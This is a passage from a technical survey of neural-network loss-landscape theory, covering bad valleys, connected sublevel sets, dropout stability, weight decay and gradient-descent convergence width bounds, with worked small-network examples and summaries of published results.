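| Li and colleagues | Any continuous | The last hidden layer | Any | Bad basins |
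| Li and colleagues | Any continuous, but monotonic after the wide layer | Any one hidden layer | Never increasing from the wide layer on | Bad basins |

All four results require a convex penalty. The results by Li and colleagues also require some input coordinate to have a different value in every example, which a tiny change to the data can ensure.

Li and colleagues also show that the number N cannot be lowered in general. For any N different one-dimensional inputs, they construct a network with one hidden layer of N − 1 neurons that has a strict bad minimum. The neurons' N − 1 lists of responses span at most a hyperplane in the N-dimensional space of possible outputs. They choose targets so that the line from the current outputs to the targets is perpendicular to this hyperplane, which means no change to the output weights brings the outputs closer. They then choose the slope and curvature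 of the activation so that any small change to the input weights bends the responses away from the targets. This would be impossible with N independent lists, because they would span the whole space and leave no perpendicular direction.

This construction uses targets and an activation chosen to produce a bad local minimum, so it does not show that ordinary narrow networks have such minima on ordinary data. Li and colleagues do find one with a standard activation, Swish, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)). The network is a single neuron without a bias, the inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the targets are about −99.9, −1.2 and 6.5. When the input and output weights are both 1, the sum of squared errors is about 10,022, and every small change to the weights increases it. With input weight −12.8 and output weight 359, the error is only about 44.

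Practical networks are sometimes this wide. Li and colleagues note that the ImageNet competition had about 1.2 million training images, while the widest layers of two well-known image networks, VGG and Inception, have 3 million and 1.3 million neurons. However, these theorems are about fully connected networks, and VGG and Inception are convolutional, so many of their neurons share the same weights.

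### Measuring width against the activation

N is a natural threshold because each output neuron produces N numbers on N examples. Venturi and colleagues use a more general measure, the upper intrinsic dimension, for networks with one hidden layer and no separate biases. It is the largest number of linearly independent functions that a single hidden neuron can compute as its input weights vary, where functions that agree on the data count as the same. If the hidden layer has at least that many neurons, the loss has no bad valleys.

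The dimension is at most N on N examples, so N neurons are enough to remove bad valleys for any continuous activation. Venturi and colleagues' result holds even for a linear activation because they define a bad valley relative to the network's own global minimum.

For some activations the dimension stays small however many examples there are. With two inputs and the activation z², a neuron computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², a weighted sum of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The dimension is 3, so three neurons are enough to remove bad valleys even with a million examples. With ten inputs the dimension is 55. For squared error and a single output, Venturi and colleagues lower the requirement for this activation to 2n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of inputs, so ten inputs need 21 neurons instead of 55. They also prove that linear networks of any depth and width have no bad valleys under squared error. Neither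 kind of network can fit arbitrary labels on a large dataset, so a network doesn't need that ability to have a loss surface without bad valleys.

When the loss is instead an average over infinitely many possible inputs, the intrinsic dimension is finite only if the activation is a polynomial. For their negative result, Venturi and colleagues use the lower intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of neurons that can compute every function in the collection. This is also infinite for the common non-polynomial activations. They prove that for every width, some data distribution produces bad valleys, provided the inputs have at least two dimensions, the loss is squared error, and the activation is non-negative and not a polynomial. ReLU, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) meet the conditions on the activation. The theorem does not cover leaky ReLU, because it takes negative values.

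A network with one ReLU neuron can have a bad valley. Suppose the input (1, 0) has target 1 and the input (0, 1) has target −2. If the output weight is positive, the network cannot output a negative number, so the squared error on the second example is at least 4. The total loss is 4 when the neuron fits the first example exactly. If the output weight is negative, the neuron can fit the second example instead, which lowers the total to 1. But to go from positive to negative, the output weight must pass through zero, where the network outputs 0 for both examples and the loss is 1 + 4 = 5. The settings with positive output weight and loss below 5 therefore form a bad valley. Adding a second neuron removes this valley, as the theorem for N neurons implies. While the first neuron fits the first example, the second can turn towards the other input with its output weight at zero, and then that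 weight can decrease to −2.

For a wider network, Venturi and colleagues choose a harder target. Fitting part of it takes all p neurons with positive output weights, and fitting the rest takes one neuron with a negative output weight. When an output weight changes sign, it passes through zero, leaving only p − 1 neurons to contribute, and these fit the first part badly. By scaling the targets, Venturi and colleagues can make both the barrier and the gap to the best loss as large as they like.

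This does not contradict the theorem for N neurons, which fixes a finite dataset first and then shows that a network with N neurons has no bad valley. The result here fixes the width first and then chooses a distribution that is too complicated for a network of that width.

Such distributions may be rare in practice, and Venturi and colleagues give some evidence that they matter less for typical starting points. They consider activations such as ReLU, a single output, squared error, and input weights and biases drawn at random. With high probability, a descent path then leads to a loss close to that of the best possible predictor, though bad valleys may still exist. The remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, apart from logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The path changes only the output weights, so the result doesn't depend on the network learning useful features.

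### The same path for any labels

The proofs for layers of N neurons work by making the network able to fit any labels. In the two-neuron example, the shift of output weight and the change of bias don't depend on the targets. Only the last step, solving two linear equations for the final output weights, uses the targets. These equations have a solution for every pair of targets. If the targets were a and b instead of 1 and 0, the final output weights would be 5a/6 + b/12 and (5b − 10a)/3.

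The same is true of Nguyen's general theorem. The lowest conceivable loss depends on the penalty and not on the training data, and the network can get arbitrarily close to it for every set of labels. If someone shuffled the labels of a photograph collection at random, a wide enough network would still have no bad valleys, and a path would still lead to settings that reproduce the shuffled labels. Venturi and colleagues warn that their own proof for N neurons bypasses the structure that matters when the loss covers the whole data distribution, which may be more relevant to performance on new inputs.

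A path can therefore reach a goal even if it depends on a mechanism that is useless until complete, because the parts can form in idle neurons at constant loss and be connected only at the end. But the freedom to choose the idle neurons' parameters also leaves the network's behaviour on inputs outside the training set undetermined. In the two-neuron example, second biases of −1.5 and −1.2 both lead to networks that fit the two training examples exactly, but for the new input 3 the first network outputs −2.5 and the second about −1.43.

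## When all low-loss solutions form one connected region

A loss surface without bad valleys can still have several separate, equally deep valleys. This can happen in networks with a layer of exactly N neurons, even with only two training examples.

Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 have the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network has two leaky-ReLU neurons and two outputs, and the outputs have no biases. The first neuron has input weight −1 and bias 2, so its activations on the two inputs are 1 and 0. The second has input weight 1 and bias −1, so its activations are 0 and 1. If the first neuron connects to the first output and the second neuron to the second output, each with weight 1, and the other output weights are 0, the network fits both examples exactly. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights and biases, gives a network that computes the same function but lies at a different point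 on the loss surface.

Every continuous path between these two points passes through a setting where the loss is at least 1. The responses form a 2-by-2 matrix with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. Its determinant is 1 before the swap and −1 after it, so it must be zero somewhere on the path. At that point the two neurons' responses are proportional, the outputs for both examples are multiples of a single vector, and the summed squared error is at least 1. For any c below 1, the two points therefore lie in separate pieces of the sublevel set. Both pieces contain settings with zero loss, so neither is a bad valley.

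A descent path that starts with a loss below 1 stays in the piece of the sublevel set where it started. In this example, that doesn't exclude any function, because swapping the neurons turns any network in one piece into a network in the other that computes the same function. In other cases, separate pieces could contain networks that behave differently on new inputs, and the starting point would then limit which of them a descent path can reach. If every sublevel set is connected, there is only one piece at each loss level, so the starting point doesn't impose this limit.

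### Carrying one network into another

Nguyen proved in 2019 that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons. The other conditions are the same as in the theorem on bad valleys, except that the wide layer must be the first hidden layer. For ReLU, the theorem requires at least 2N neurons in every hidden layer.

The proof takes any two networks A and B with loss at most c and builds a path between them on which the loss never exceeds c. It first uses redundant neurons, as in the proof about bad valleys, to give each network's first layer N linearly independent lists of responses.

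Next, the proof replaces A's first layer with B's. N neurons with independent lists are enough to supply A's second layer, so the proof shifts all outgoing weight onto N such neurons. At least N other neurons now have no outgoing weight, and the proof gives them the input weights and biases of N neurons from B whose lists are independent. These copies can also produce anything the second layer needs, so the proof moves A's outgoing weights onto them without changing what the second layer receives. It can then replace A's old neurons with the rest of B's first layer. The two networks now have the same first layer, and A's outputs on the training examples never changed along the way.

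If there is only one hidden layer, A and B now differ only in their output weights, and a straight line between these finishes the path. The loss is convex in the output weights, so along this line it never exceeds the larger of the losses at the ends. With more layers, the proof moves A's later weight matrices to B's values while adjusting the second layer's weights to keep the outputs constant. Every matrix must keep full rank along the way, which is possible because the layers get strictly narrower, so the matrices are not square, and the full-rank matrices of any non-square shape form a connected set. Full-rank square matrices instead form two separate groups, one with positive determinants and one with negative, as in the two-neuron example. Finally, the proof moves the outputs of both networks in straight lines to the same low-loss outputs, where the two paths meet.

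The theorem applies to every pair of networks, however differently they behave outside the training set. Suppose the delivery robot's network met the conditions, and one setting of its weights made the robot seek out addresses while another made it seek out red doors. If both settings had zero training loss, a path of zero-loss settings would connect them.

Nguyen notes that Venturi and colleagues had already proved connectedness for networks with one hidden layer and squared error when the width is more than twice the intrinsic dimension. That threshold can be far below 2N. In the earlier example with ten inputs and the activation z², the intrinsic dimension is 55, so any width above 110 is enough.

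### One spare neuron is enough

*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers the requirement from 2N to N + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer, for leaky ReLU and similar activations. With a million training examples, that is 1,000,001 neurons instead of two million.

The new proof replaces A's neurons one at a time. Among N + 1 lists of N numbers, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so the proof can make one neuron idle while keeping the loss constant. It then changes the idle neuron's input weights to match those of the neuron due for replacement, and transfers that neuron's outgoing weights to the copy. The neuron due for replacement is now idle, so its weights can be changed to those of its counterpart in B. The proof repeats these steps until the whole first layer matches B's.

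A third neuron therefore removes the ridge in the two-neuron example. While its outgoing weights are zero, we can change its input weights to match the first neuron's, then gradually shift the first neuron's outgoing weights to it. In the same way, we can then replace the second neuron with the first, and the third with the second. This swaps the two original neurons and leaves the third idle again, with the loss at zero throughout. With three neurons, the response matrix has two rows and three columns, so it has no determinant that could change sign.

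For networks with one hidden layer, Nguyen proves that N + 1 is the smallest width that guarantees connected sublevel sets. With N or fewer neurons, the set of global minima is disconnected whenever the network can fit the data exactly and the targets include as many linearly independent vectors as there are hidden neurons. The proof uses the determinant argument from the two-neuron example. The condition on the targets requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so for a classifier with ten outputs, the proof covers hidden layers of at most ten neurons, however large N is.

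### Networks that can lose half their neurons

For narrower networks, theorists have proved connectedness only for some solutions. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from a property called dropout stability. The property is named after dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, but networks trained without dropout can have it too. A network with one hidden layer is ε-dropout stable if we can switch off at least half of its hidden neurons and multiply the outputs of the rest by some factor without raising the loss by more than ε. For deeper networks, this must be possible for the last hidden layer alone, for the last two together, and so on until all hidden layers are included.

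A path connects any two ε-dropout-stable ReLU networks, A and B, and its loss never exceeds the larger of their two losses by more than ε. With one hidden layer, the path first reduces the output weights of half of A's neurons to zero and rescales those of the others. Only the output weights change, so convexity keeps the loss within ε of its starting value. The half with zero output weights then takes on the input weights of the neurons that B can keep, and the output weights move in a straight line to use those neurons instead. The path then restores B's other half. The number of segments grows in proportion to depth, but each segment still either moves the output weights in a straight line or changes neurons that don't affect the output.

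Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a closely related construction on two convolutional VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed fairly high along the constructed path, but on the straight line between the two networks it fell as low as 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

They also prove that some spare capacity does not guarantee that all solutions are connected. For any width, they construct a dataset that two ReLU neurons can fit, but for which a network of that width has disconnected global minima. As with the bad valleys of Venturi and colleagues, the dataset is chosen after the width, so the result does not contradict the theorems for layers wider than N.

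Those disconnected minima may be ones that training rarely finds. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that SGD leads to dropout-stable networks when the layers are wide, under certain conditions. These include squared error, small steps, enough data to use each example only once, and a network output that is an average over its neurons. With one hidden layer of n neurons, a path of seven straight segments joins two trained networks with high probability. The loss on this path rises by at most a constant times √(log n / n), plus a term that vanishes with the step size. Going from 3,200 to 12,800 neurons reduces √(log n / n) from about 0.050 to 0.027.

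This result doesn't require the width to grow with the number of examples. But the constant in its bound grows exponentially with the cube of the training time, so the bound can be far too loose to predict the barrier in a particular network. For networks with several hidden layers, the width must grow in proportion to the input dimension, and the proof keeps the first and last layers fixed during training.

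In experiments that trained all layers, Shevchenko and Mondelli removed half the neurons from each hidden layer. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error on MNIST rose from under 2% to about 3%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from under 14% to under 16%, though that network received features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. They also found paths between pairs of networks whose initial weights came from differently shaped distributions. The trained weights still had different distributions, so neither network was a reordering of the other, yet the error stayed roughly constant along each path.

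### Retraining the neurons that remain

Ordinary networks often fail the dropout test, especially when it removes neurons from the first few layers. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, 2021) replaces it with a test that is easier to pass, in which the remaining neurons can be retrained instead of only rescaled.

In both networks, choose at least half of the neurons in each of the H hidden layers, and call these the kept neurons. For each hidden layer l, consider a subnetwork that takes the responses of that layer's kept neurons as its inputs and passes them through the neurons that were not kept in later layers. For l = 0, it starts from the original inputs. Let Q_l be the lowest loss that this subnetwork can approach when all its weights are free to change. Then for any ε > 0, a path joins the two networks with

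maximum loss on the path ≤ max{L(θ), Q₀(θ), Q₁(θ), …, Q_H(θ)} + ε

where the maximum on the right is over both networks θ. The proof silences the neurons that were not kept, starting with the last hidden layer. Once they are idle, it can build a retrained subnetwork in them at constant loss and then move the output weights across in a straight line. Dropout stability is the special case in which rescaled old weights already give a low enough loss.

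The retrained subnetwork can reach a low loss if it has enough capacity to memorize the training set. Two consecutive ReLU layers can do this when the product of their widths is large compared with N, so each width only has to be of order √N. Let a and b be the widths of the last two hidden layers, in that order, m the number of outputs, and k the number of kept neurons in the last hidden layer. The corollary by Nguyen and colleagues requires k to be at least b/2, and

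4 · ⌊a/8⌋ · ⌊(b − k)/(4m)⌋ ≥ N

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It also requires ReLU, distinct inputs and targets between −1 and 1, and sets three conditions on the responses of both networks:

- If we refit the output weights using only the k kept neurons, the loss ends up at most δ above the network's own loss.
- Half of the neurons in the second-to-last hidden layer, d in number, give responses in generic position, which means that no hyperplane in their d-dimensional space contains more than d of the N response vectors.
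- In every earlier hidden layer, the responses to the N examples remain distinct when we leave out one neuron.

The loss on the path then exceeds the larger of the two networks' losses by at most δ, plus an arbitrarily small amount.

Generic position is a strict condition for ReLU networks. All examples on which a neuron outputs zero lie on one hyperplane, so each of the d neurons can be inactive on at most d examples. MNIST has 60,000 examples and ten classes. If the last two hidden layers have equal width and we keep half of the last one, the inequality requires at least 3,120 neurons in each. At that width, d is 1,560, and each of the d neurons would have to be active on more than 97% of the examples.

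A further corollary requires each hidden layer to have only twice as many neurons as there are classes. It applies to classification with cross-entropy when linear boundaries can separate each class from the others, using either the original inputs or a suitable subset of the neurons in any hidden layer. This width is enough because one neuron per class can pass the separation on to the next layer. Linear separability is a strong assumption, since a linear classifier could already solve such a task without any hidden layers.

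| Pairs of solutions joined | Width needed for MNIST | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All, by the 2019 theorem | 120,000 in the first hidden layer | Leaky ReLU or similar, later layers strictly narrower |
| All, by the 2021 theorem | 60,001 in the first hidden layer | The same |
| Some, by the √N corollary | 3,120 in each of the last two hidden layers | ReLU, responses in generic position |
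| Some, by the corollary on separable classes | 20 in every hidden layer | Linearly separable classes in the inputs and every hidden layer |

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the general bound on trained networks by sampling 20 random halves of each layer and retraining the subnetworks. They tested a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 245 neurons on MNIST, one with five hidden layers of 500 neurons on CIFAR-10, and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. In all three cases, the bound stayed close to the original training loss. Removing half the neurons and rescaling the rest led to a much higher loss when the first few layers were included, even in the best of 200 attempts.

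For networks with two hidden layers, the new bound was close to zero once each layer had about 200 neurons on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons on MNIST, and networks with 3,000 neurons were still far from it on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues point out that 200 and 500 are roughly √N, as the corollary predicts. But these networks are much too small to satisfy the corollary's inequality. At width 245, the left side is only 360, compared with 60,000 examples. The measurements therefore support the general bound, but the corollary can't explain the low loss at these widths.

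### The shape of the zero-loss set

Fitting N examples exactly with m outputs means solving Nm equations in P parameters. If the activation is smooth, Sard's theorem implies that, for almost all targets, these equations are independent at every solution. The zero-loss set is then either empty or a smooth surface with P − Nm dimensions. The two-weight network has two parameters and one equation, so its zero-loss set is a curve. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 795,010 parameters, and the MNIST training set gives 600,000 equations, so any exact solutions would typically form a surface with 195,010 dimensions. Moving along this surface generally changes the network's outputs on new inputs but not on the training examples.

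Such a surface can still have several pieces, just as the hyperbola has two branches. One reason is that reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten different neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and a deeper network has the product of its layers' counts. Without a spare neuron, some of these copies can lie in separate pieces. If each layer has one idle neuron, any two neurons in a layer can swap places through it without changing the network's output, so a path of constant output joins all the copies. Nguyen and colleagues use such swaps in their proof.

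Consider a ReLU network without biases that has to output 1 for both of the inputs 1 and −1. One neuron with a positive input weight can fit the first example, and one with a negative input weight can fit the second. With two neurons, there are two possible orders, and they lie in separate pieces of the low-loss region. Switching between them requires each neuron's input weight to pass through zero. At that point the neuron outputs zero for both inputs, the other neuron can fit only one example, and the summed squared error is at least 1. Adding a third neuron connects the pieces. There are then six ways to arrange a positive, a negative and an idle neuron, and shifting either active neuron's contribution to the idle one leads to another arrangement. These shifts connect all six arrangements in a ring.

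### What weight decay changes

The theorems on connected sublevel sets apply to losses that depend only on the network's outputs. But training often includes weight decay, which in its simplest form adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Two networks with the same outputs can then have different losses, so changing idle neurons along a path can raise the loss.

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, study networks with such penalties by converting the training problem into an equivalent convex one. For networks with one hidden layer and a single output, they show that the topology of the set of global optima goes through a phase transition as the width changes. They also construct problems with a continuum of optimal solutions, and extend their connectivity results to networks with several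 outputs and to some three-layer networks.

The example with inputs 1 and −1 has a transition of this kind. Suppose we add weight decay, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, to the squared error. With two neurons, every weight in the best solution has size √0.9, or about 0.95, and the total loss is 0.38. Without the penalty, each order of the neurons had an unbounded surface of solutions, because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons. The penalty reduces each surface to a single point. Any path between the two points reaches a loss of at least 1.19, because it passes through a point where one neuron outputs zero for both inputs.

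With three neurons, the optimal solutions form a closed loop made up of six moves. In each move, both weights of the idle neuron grow together while those of an active neuron shrink, so that the squares of their input weights always add up to 0.9. Halfway through, all four weights have a size of about 0.67. The outputs and the penalty stay constant throughout, whereas copying the active neuron's input weight into the idle neuron first, as in the earlier proofs, would raise the loss. Adding one neuron has turned two isolated optima into a connected set, but every network in that set computes the same function, 0.9|x|.

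## From a path that exists to a path that gradient descent follows

If a loss surface has no bad valleys, a descent path to low loss exists from every starting point. Saying that gradient descent follows such a path is a stronger claim, and saying that it reaches low loss in a feasible number of steps is stronger still. Nguyen's theorems establish only that the path exists, and Nguyen says only that connected sublevel sets "arguably" make the surface more favourable to gradient descent.

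### Where gradient descent leaves the constructed path

Some steps of the paths in Nguyen's proofs change the input weights and biases of idle neurons. The gradient in those parameters is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them, and training that succeeds must take a different path.

The earlier example with two identical leaky-ReLU neurons, inputs 1 and 2, and targets 1 and 0 has such a path. At the starting point, the loss has a non-zero slope only along the two biases. The constructed path lowers the second bias to −1.5, but gradient descent raises both biases. With very small steps, it keeps the neurons identical and still brings the loss to zero. Each neuron ends with an input weight of about −0.59, a bias of about 1.17 and an output weight of about 0.85. We can calculate this endpoint because, for each neuron, the squared input weight plus the squared bias minus the squared output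 weight stays constant during training.

The two paths end at different functions. For the new input 3, the network at the end of the constructed path outputs −2.5, while the network gradient descent finds outputs −0.1.

### Saddles that take exponentially long to leave

Gradient descent from a random starting point almost never converges to a strict saddle, which is a saddle that curves downwards in some direction, but it can stay near one for a long time. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the function x₁² − x₂², which has a saddle at the origin. With a step size of ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. x₂ takes 12 steps to exceed 1 if it starts at 0.01, and 35 if it starts at one millionth.

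A single saddle therefore causes little delay unless the starting point is extremely close to the line x₂ = 0, but a sequence of saddles can cause a much longer one. Suppose the loss near one saddle is −γx₁² + Lx₂², and that x₂ is the direction leading away from the next saddle. While x₁ grows, x₂ shrinks, so gradient descent arrives at the next saddle with a tiny x₂ that has to grow back. By the time it leaves, it has taken at least about (L + γ)/γ times as many steps as it needed to leave the previous saddle.

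Du and colleagues join d such saddles into one smooth function of d variables, for which the factor is about 3.7. Gradient descent needs more than 135,000 steps to reach a minimum when d is 10, and more than 68 billion when d is 20, even from a random starting point in an ordinary cube around the origin. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a two-dimensional function with a similar delay.

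Adding a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small removes the delay, because it restores x₂ to roughly the size of that displacement at each saddle. Every escape then takes about the same number of steps, and the total grows only polynomially with d. Du and colleagues observed both patterns in simulations with five and ten variables.

SGD's noise doesn't guarantee a fast escape, because the proofs require noise in every direction. Du and colleagues expect that SGD without such noise would also need exponential time in the worst case. The guarantee also covers only strict saddles, and Kawaguchi showed that deep linear networks have non-strict ones too. However, the function in the exponential-time result was constructed to make gradient descent slow and is not the loss of a neural network. Du and colleagues leave open the possibility that gradient descent works well on functions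 with more structure.

### An inequality that forces convergence

Many convergence proofs in optimization rely on convexity, but the loss of an overparameterized network is generally not convex even close to a global minimum, because the zero-loss set is curved. For the two-weight loss (1 − vw)², the points (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of about 0.003, where convexity would require zero.

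Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, replace convexity with a variant of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which they call PL*. A non-negative loss satisfies it in a region if some μ > 0 exists such that, everywhere in the region,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ)

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddles or bad minima. The inequality also determines how fast the loss falls. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the loss decreases at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least μL, and therefore

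L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ(0)) · e^(−μt)

The right-hand side of the original condition contains the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that this makes the condition impossible to verify at a single point, which may be why optimization researchers seldom used it. PL* avoids this problem by using the loss itself instead.

On the two-weight surface, ‖∇L‖² = 4(v² + w²)L, so PL* holds everywhere outside a small disc around the saddle at the origin. The inequality also limits the length of the path the weights take to at most 2√(L(θ(0))/μ). From (2, 1), where the loss is 1, we can take μ = 14.4 along the whole path, so its length is at most 0.53. Gradient descent with very small steps ends near (1.82, 0.55), which is 0.49 from the start.

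For a network trained on N examples, μ depends on the tangent kernel, an N-by-N matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of f(xᵢ; θ) and f(xⱼ; θ). Each entry measures how much a small step along the gradient of one example's output changes the other example's output. For squared error, Liu and colleagues show that μ can be taken to be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. If that eigenvalue is positive, small changes to the weights can move the N outputs in any combination of directions.

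The kernel can have full rank only if the network has at least N parameters. With P parameters, the points where the kernel loses rank typically form a set with P − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. The two-weight network has P = 2 and N = 1, so this set has dimension zero and consists of a single point, the saddle. The more parameters a network has, the smaller this set is compared with the whole space.

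Gradient descent must still avoid these points. Liu and colleagues prove that if PL* holds in a ball of radius of order 1/μ around the starting point, the ball contains a global minimum and both gradient descent and SGD converge to one exponentially fast. They also show that very wide networks meet this condition near a random starting point because their kernel hardly changes there, with the change in its smallest eigenvalue shrinking in proportion to 1/√width.

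### How wide the network must be

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, work out the required width for a network with one hidden layer of p ReLU neurons. The network outputs

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ aᵣ · max(wᵣ · x, 0)

where each output weight aᵣ is randomly +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the input weights wᵣ start at random Gaussian values. In the main theorem, training changes only the input weights. The loss is half the summed squared error, all inputs have length 1, and no two inputs are parallel.

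If u is the list of the network's N outputs and y the list of targets, then with very small steps

du/dt = H(t)(y − u)

where H is the tangent kernel for the input weights. Its entry for two examples is their inner product times the share of neurons that are active on both. In the limit of infinite width, H at the start has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀, which is positive because no two inputs are parallel. If H stays close to that limit, the errors shrink exponentially.

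Du and colleagues have to prove three things that depend on one another. The errors shrink quickly if H stays nearly constant. H stays nearly constant if few neurons switch between active and inactive, which is true if the weights barely move. And the weights barely move if the errors shrink quickly, because the gradients then soon fade. With enough neurons, all three hold throughout training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the squared error ‖u − y‖² falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), provided that p is at least a constant times

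N⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

For 1,000 examples, the factor N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, whereas Nguyen's theorem on bad valleys requires a layer of only 1,000 neurons. The required width also grows when inputs are similar. λ₀ is 0.5 for two inputs at right angles but about 0.003 for two inputs one degree apart, which raises the required width by a factor of about 900 million. The proof works at these widths, but training may well succeed in much smaller networks. Du and colleagues say that they used only simple probability bounds and expect better ones to reduce the width.

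Nguyen reports that Allen-Zhu and others proved convergence for deep networks in which every hidden layer has a number of neurons polynomial in N and the depth. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* describes a result of this kind that also covers convolutional and residual networks. Near SGD's path, the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, and the surface is smooth enough for a step against the gradient to lower the loss. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reduces the required widths for deep ReLU networks to linear.

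For classification, the width can be smaller still. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the width only has to grow polynomially in the logarithms of N, 1/δ and the inverse of the desired error rate. Their proof relies on how well the infinite-width tangent kernel separates the classes, which differs between true and random labels, whereas Nguyen's path exists at the same width for any labels.

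### The solution nearest the start

These convergence proofs also help to determine which solution training finds. In the network studied by Du and colleagues, the bound on the error implies that no neuron's input weights move further than

(2/λ₀) · √(N/p) · ‖u(0) − y‖

from their starting values. Making the network four times as wide halves this distance. A neuron's features, meaning the patterns in the input to which it responds, therefore stay almost as they were at random initialization, and training fits the data through many tiny changes that add up.

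Over such short distances, the network's output is nearly linear in the weights. Jacot and co-authors showed in 2018 that a fixed kernel describes training exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers, for smooth activations and a finite training time. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent on the squared error is a weighted sum of the same N gradient vectors, one for each example. The total change is therefore also such a sum, and it is the shortest change that fits the data exactly. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and fits the data whenever a + b = 2. Gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. It goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), in each case reaching the solution nearest the start.

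The starting point and the training data together determine how a very wide network of this kind behaves on new inputs. Which weights are trained also matters. Du and colleagues note that training only the input weights and training only the output weights both reach zero loss but produce different functions.

A model that is linear in fixed features can still perform well on new data. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that gradient descent on deep ReLU networks can generalize at least as well as classical gradient methods with kernels. But if a learned goal depends on features not present at initialization, this theory does not describe how training could produce them.

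### Wide networks whose features move

Whether features change in a wide network depends on how the output is scaled. In the network above, we divide the sum over neurons by √p. If all p neurons shift by a distance s in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly s√p. To change the output by 1, each of 10,000 neurons needs to move only about 0.01. If we divide by p instead, making the output an average over neurons, the same shift changes the output by roughly s, so each neuron has to move a distance of about 1 however wide the network is.

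Chizat and Bach studied this second scaling, known as the mean-field limit, in 2018. With infinitely many neurons, we can describe the network by the distribution of its neurons over possible weights. The output is linear in this distribution, so a convex penalty makes the loss convex in the distribution, even though it isn't convex in the weights. Training still has to move neurons continuously and can't exchange one distribution for another. But if the initial neurons are suitably spread out and training converges, it converges to a global minimum.

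This guarantee allows features to change, but, as Du and colleagues point out, it holds only in the limit of infinitely many neurons, and for ReLU the argument is only formal. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* adds that results of this kind give little guidance on how wide a finite network must be. Shevchenko and Mondelli's bound for SGD solutions, which uses the same scaling, applies at finite width but can be very loose.

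### Students slightly wider than their teachers

Experiments that train a student network to imitate a teacher show how a few additional neurons can affect the outcome of training. The loss is again the squared error averaged over all Gaussian inputs. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually with all output weights fixed at 1, and the teacher's neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. A student with zero loss computes the same function as the teacher on every input, so the experiments test only whether training reaches zero loss.

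In this work, "overparameterized" means that the student has more neurons than the teacher, whatever the number of training examples.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved with the help of a computer that bad local minima exist when teacher and student both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. They also found some for students with one extra neuron. They first ran gradient descent until it stalled at a positive loss F. A numerical run never lands exactly on a minimum, so they then proved that one lies nearby. If the gradient there has a length of at most ε, the smallest curvature is λ, and B limits the third derivatives, then at distance t in any direction the loss is at least

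F − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

When ε is small enough, this exceeds F at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. A computer check with guaranteed precision rules out rounding errors. For six neurons, r is about one ten-millionth and the loss is about 0.025.

In that six-neuron minimum, five student neurons nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five compensate by leaning slightly towards that teacher neuron. Such minima become common as the networks grow. Safran and Shamir did 1,000 runs for each size, and the share ending in a bad minimum rose from 0.3% with six neurons to 94% with 20. With one extra student neuron, it rose from 0.1% for a teacher with eight neurons to 49.1% for one with 19. With two or more extra neurons, they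 found no bad minima for students of up to 20 neurons.

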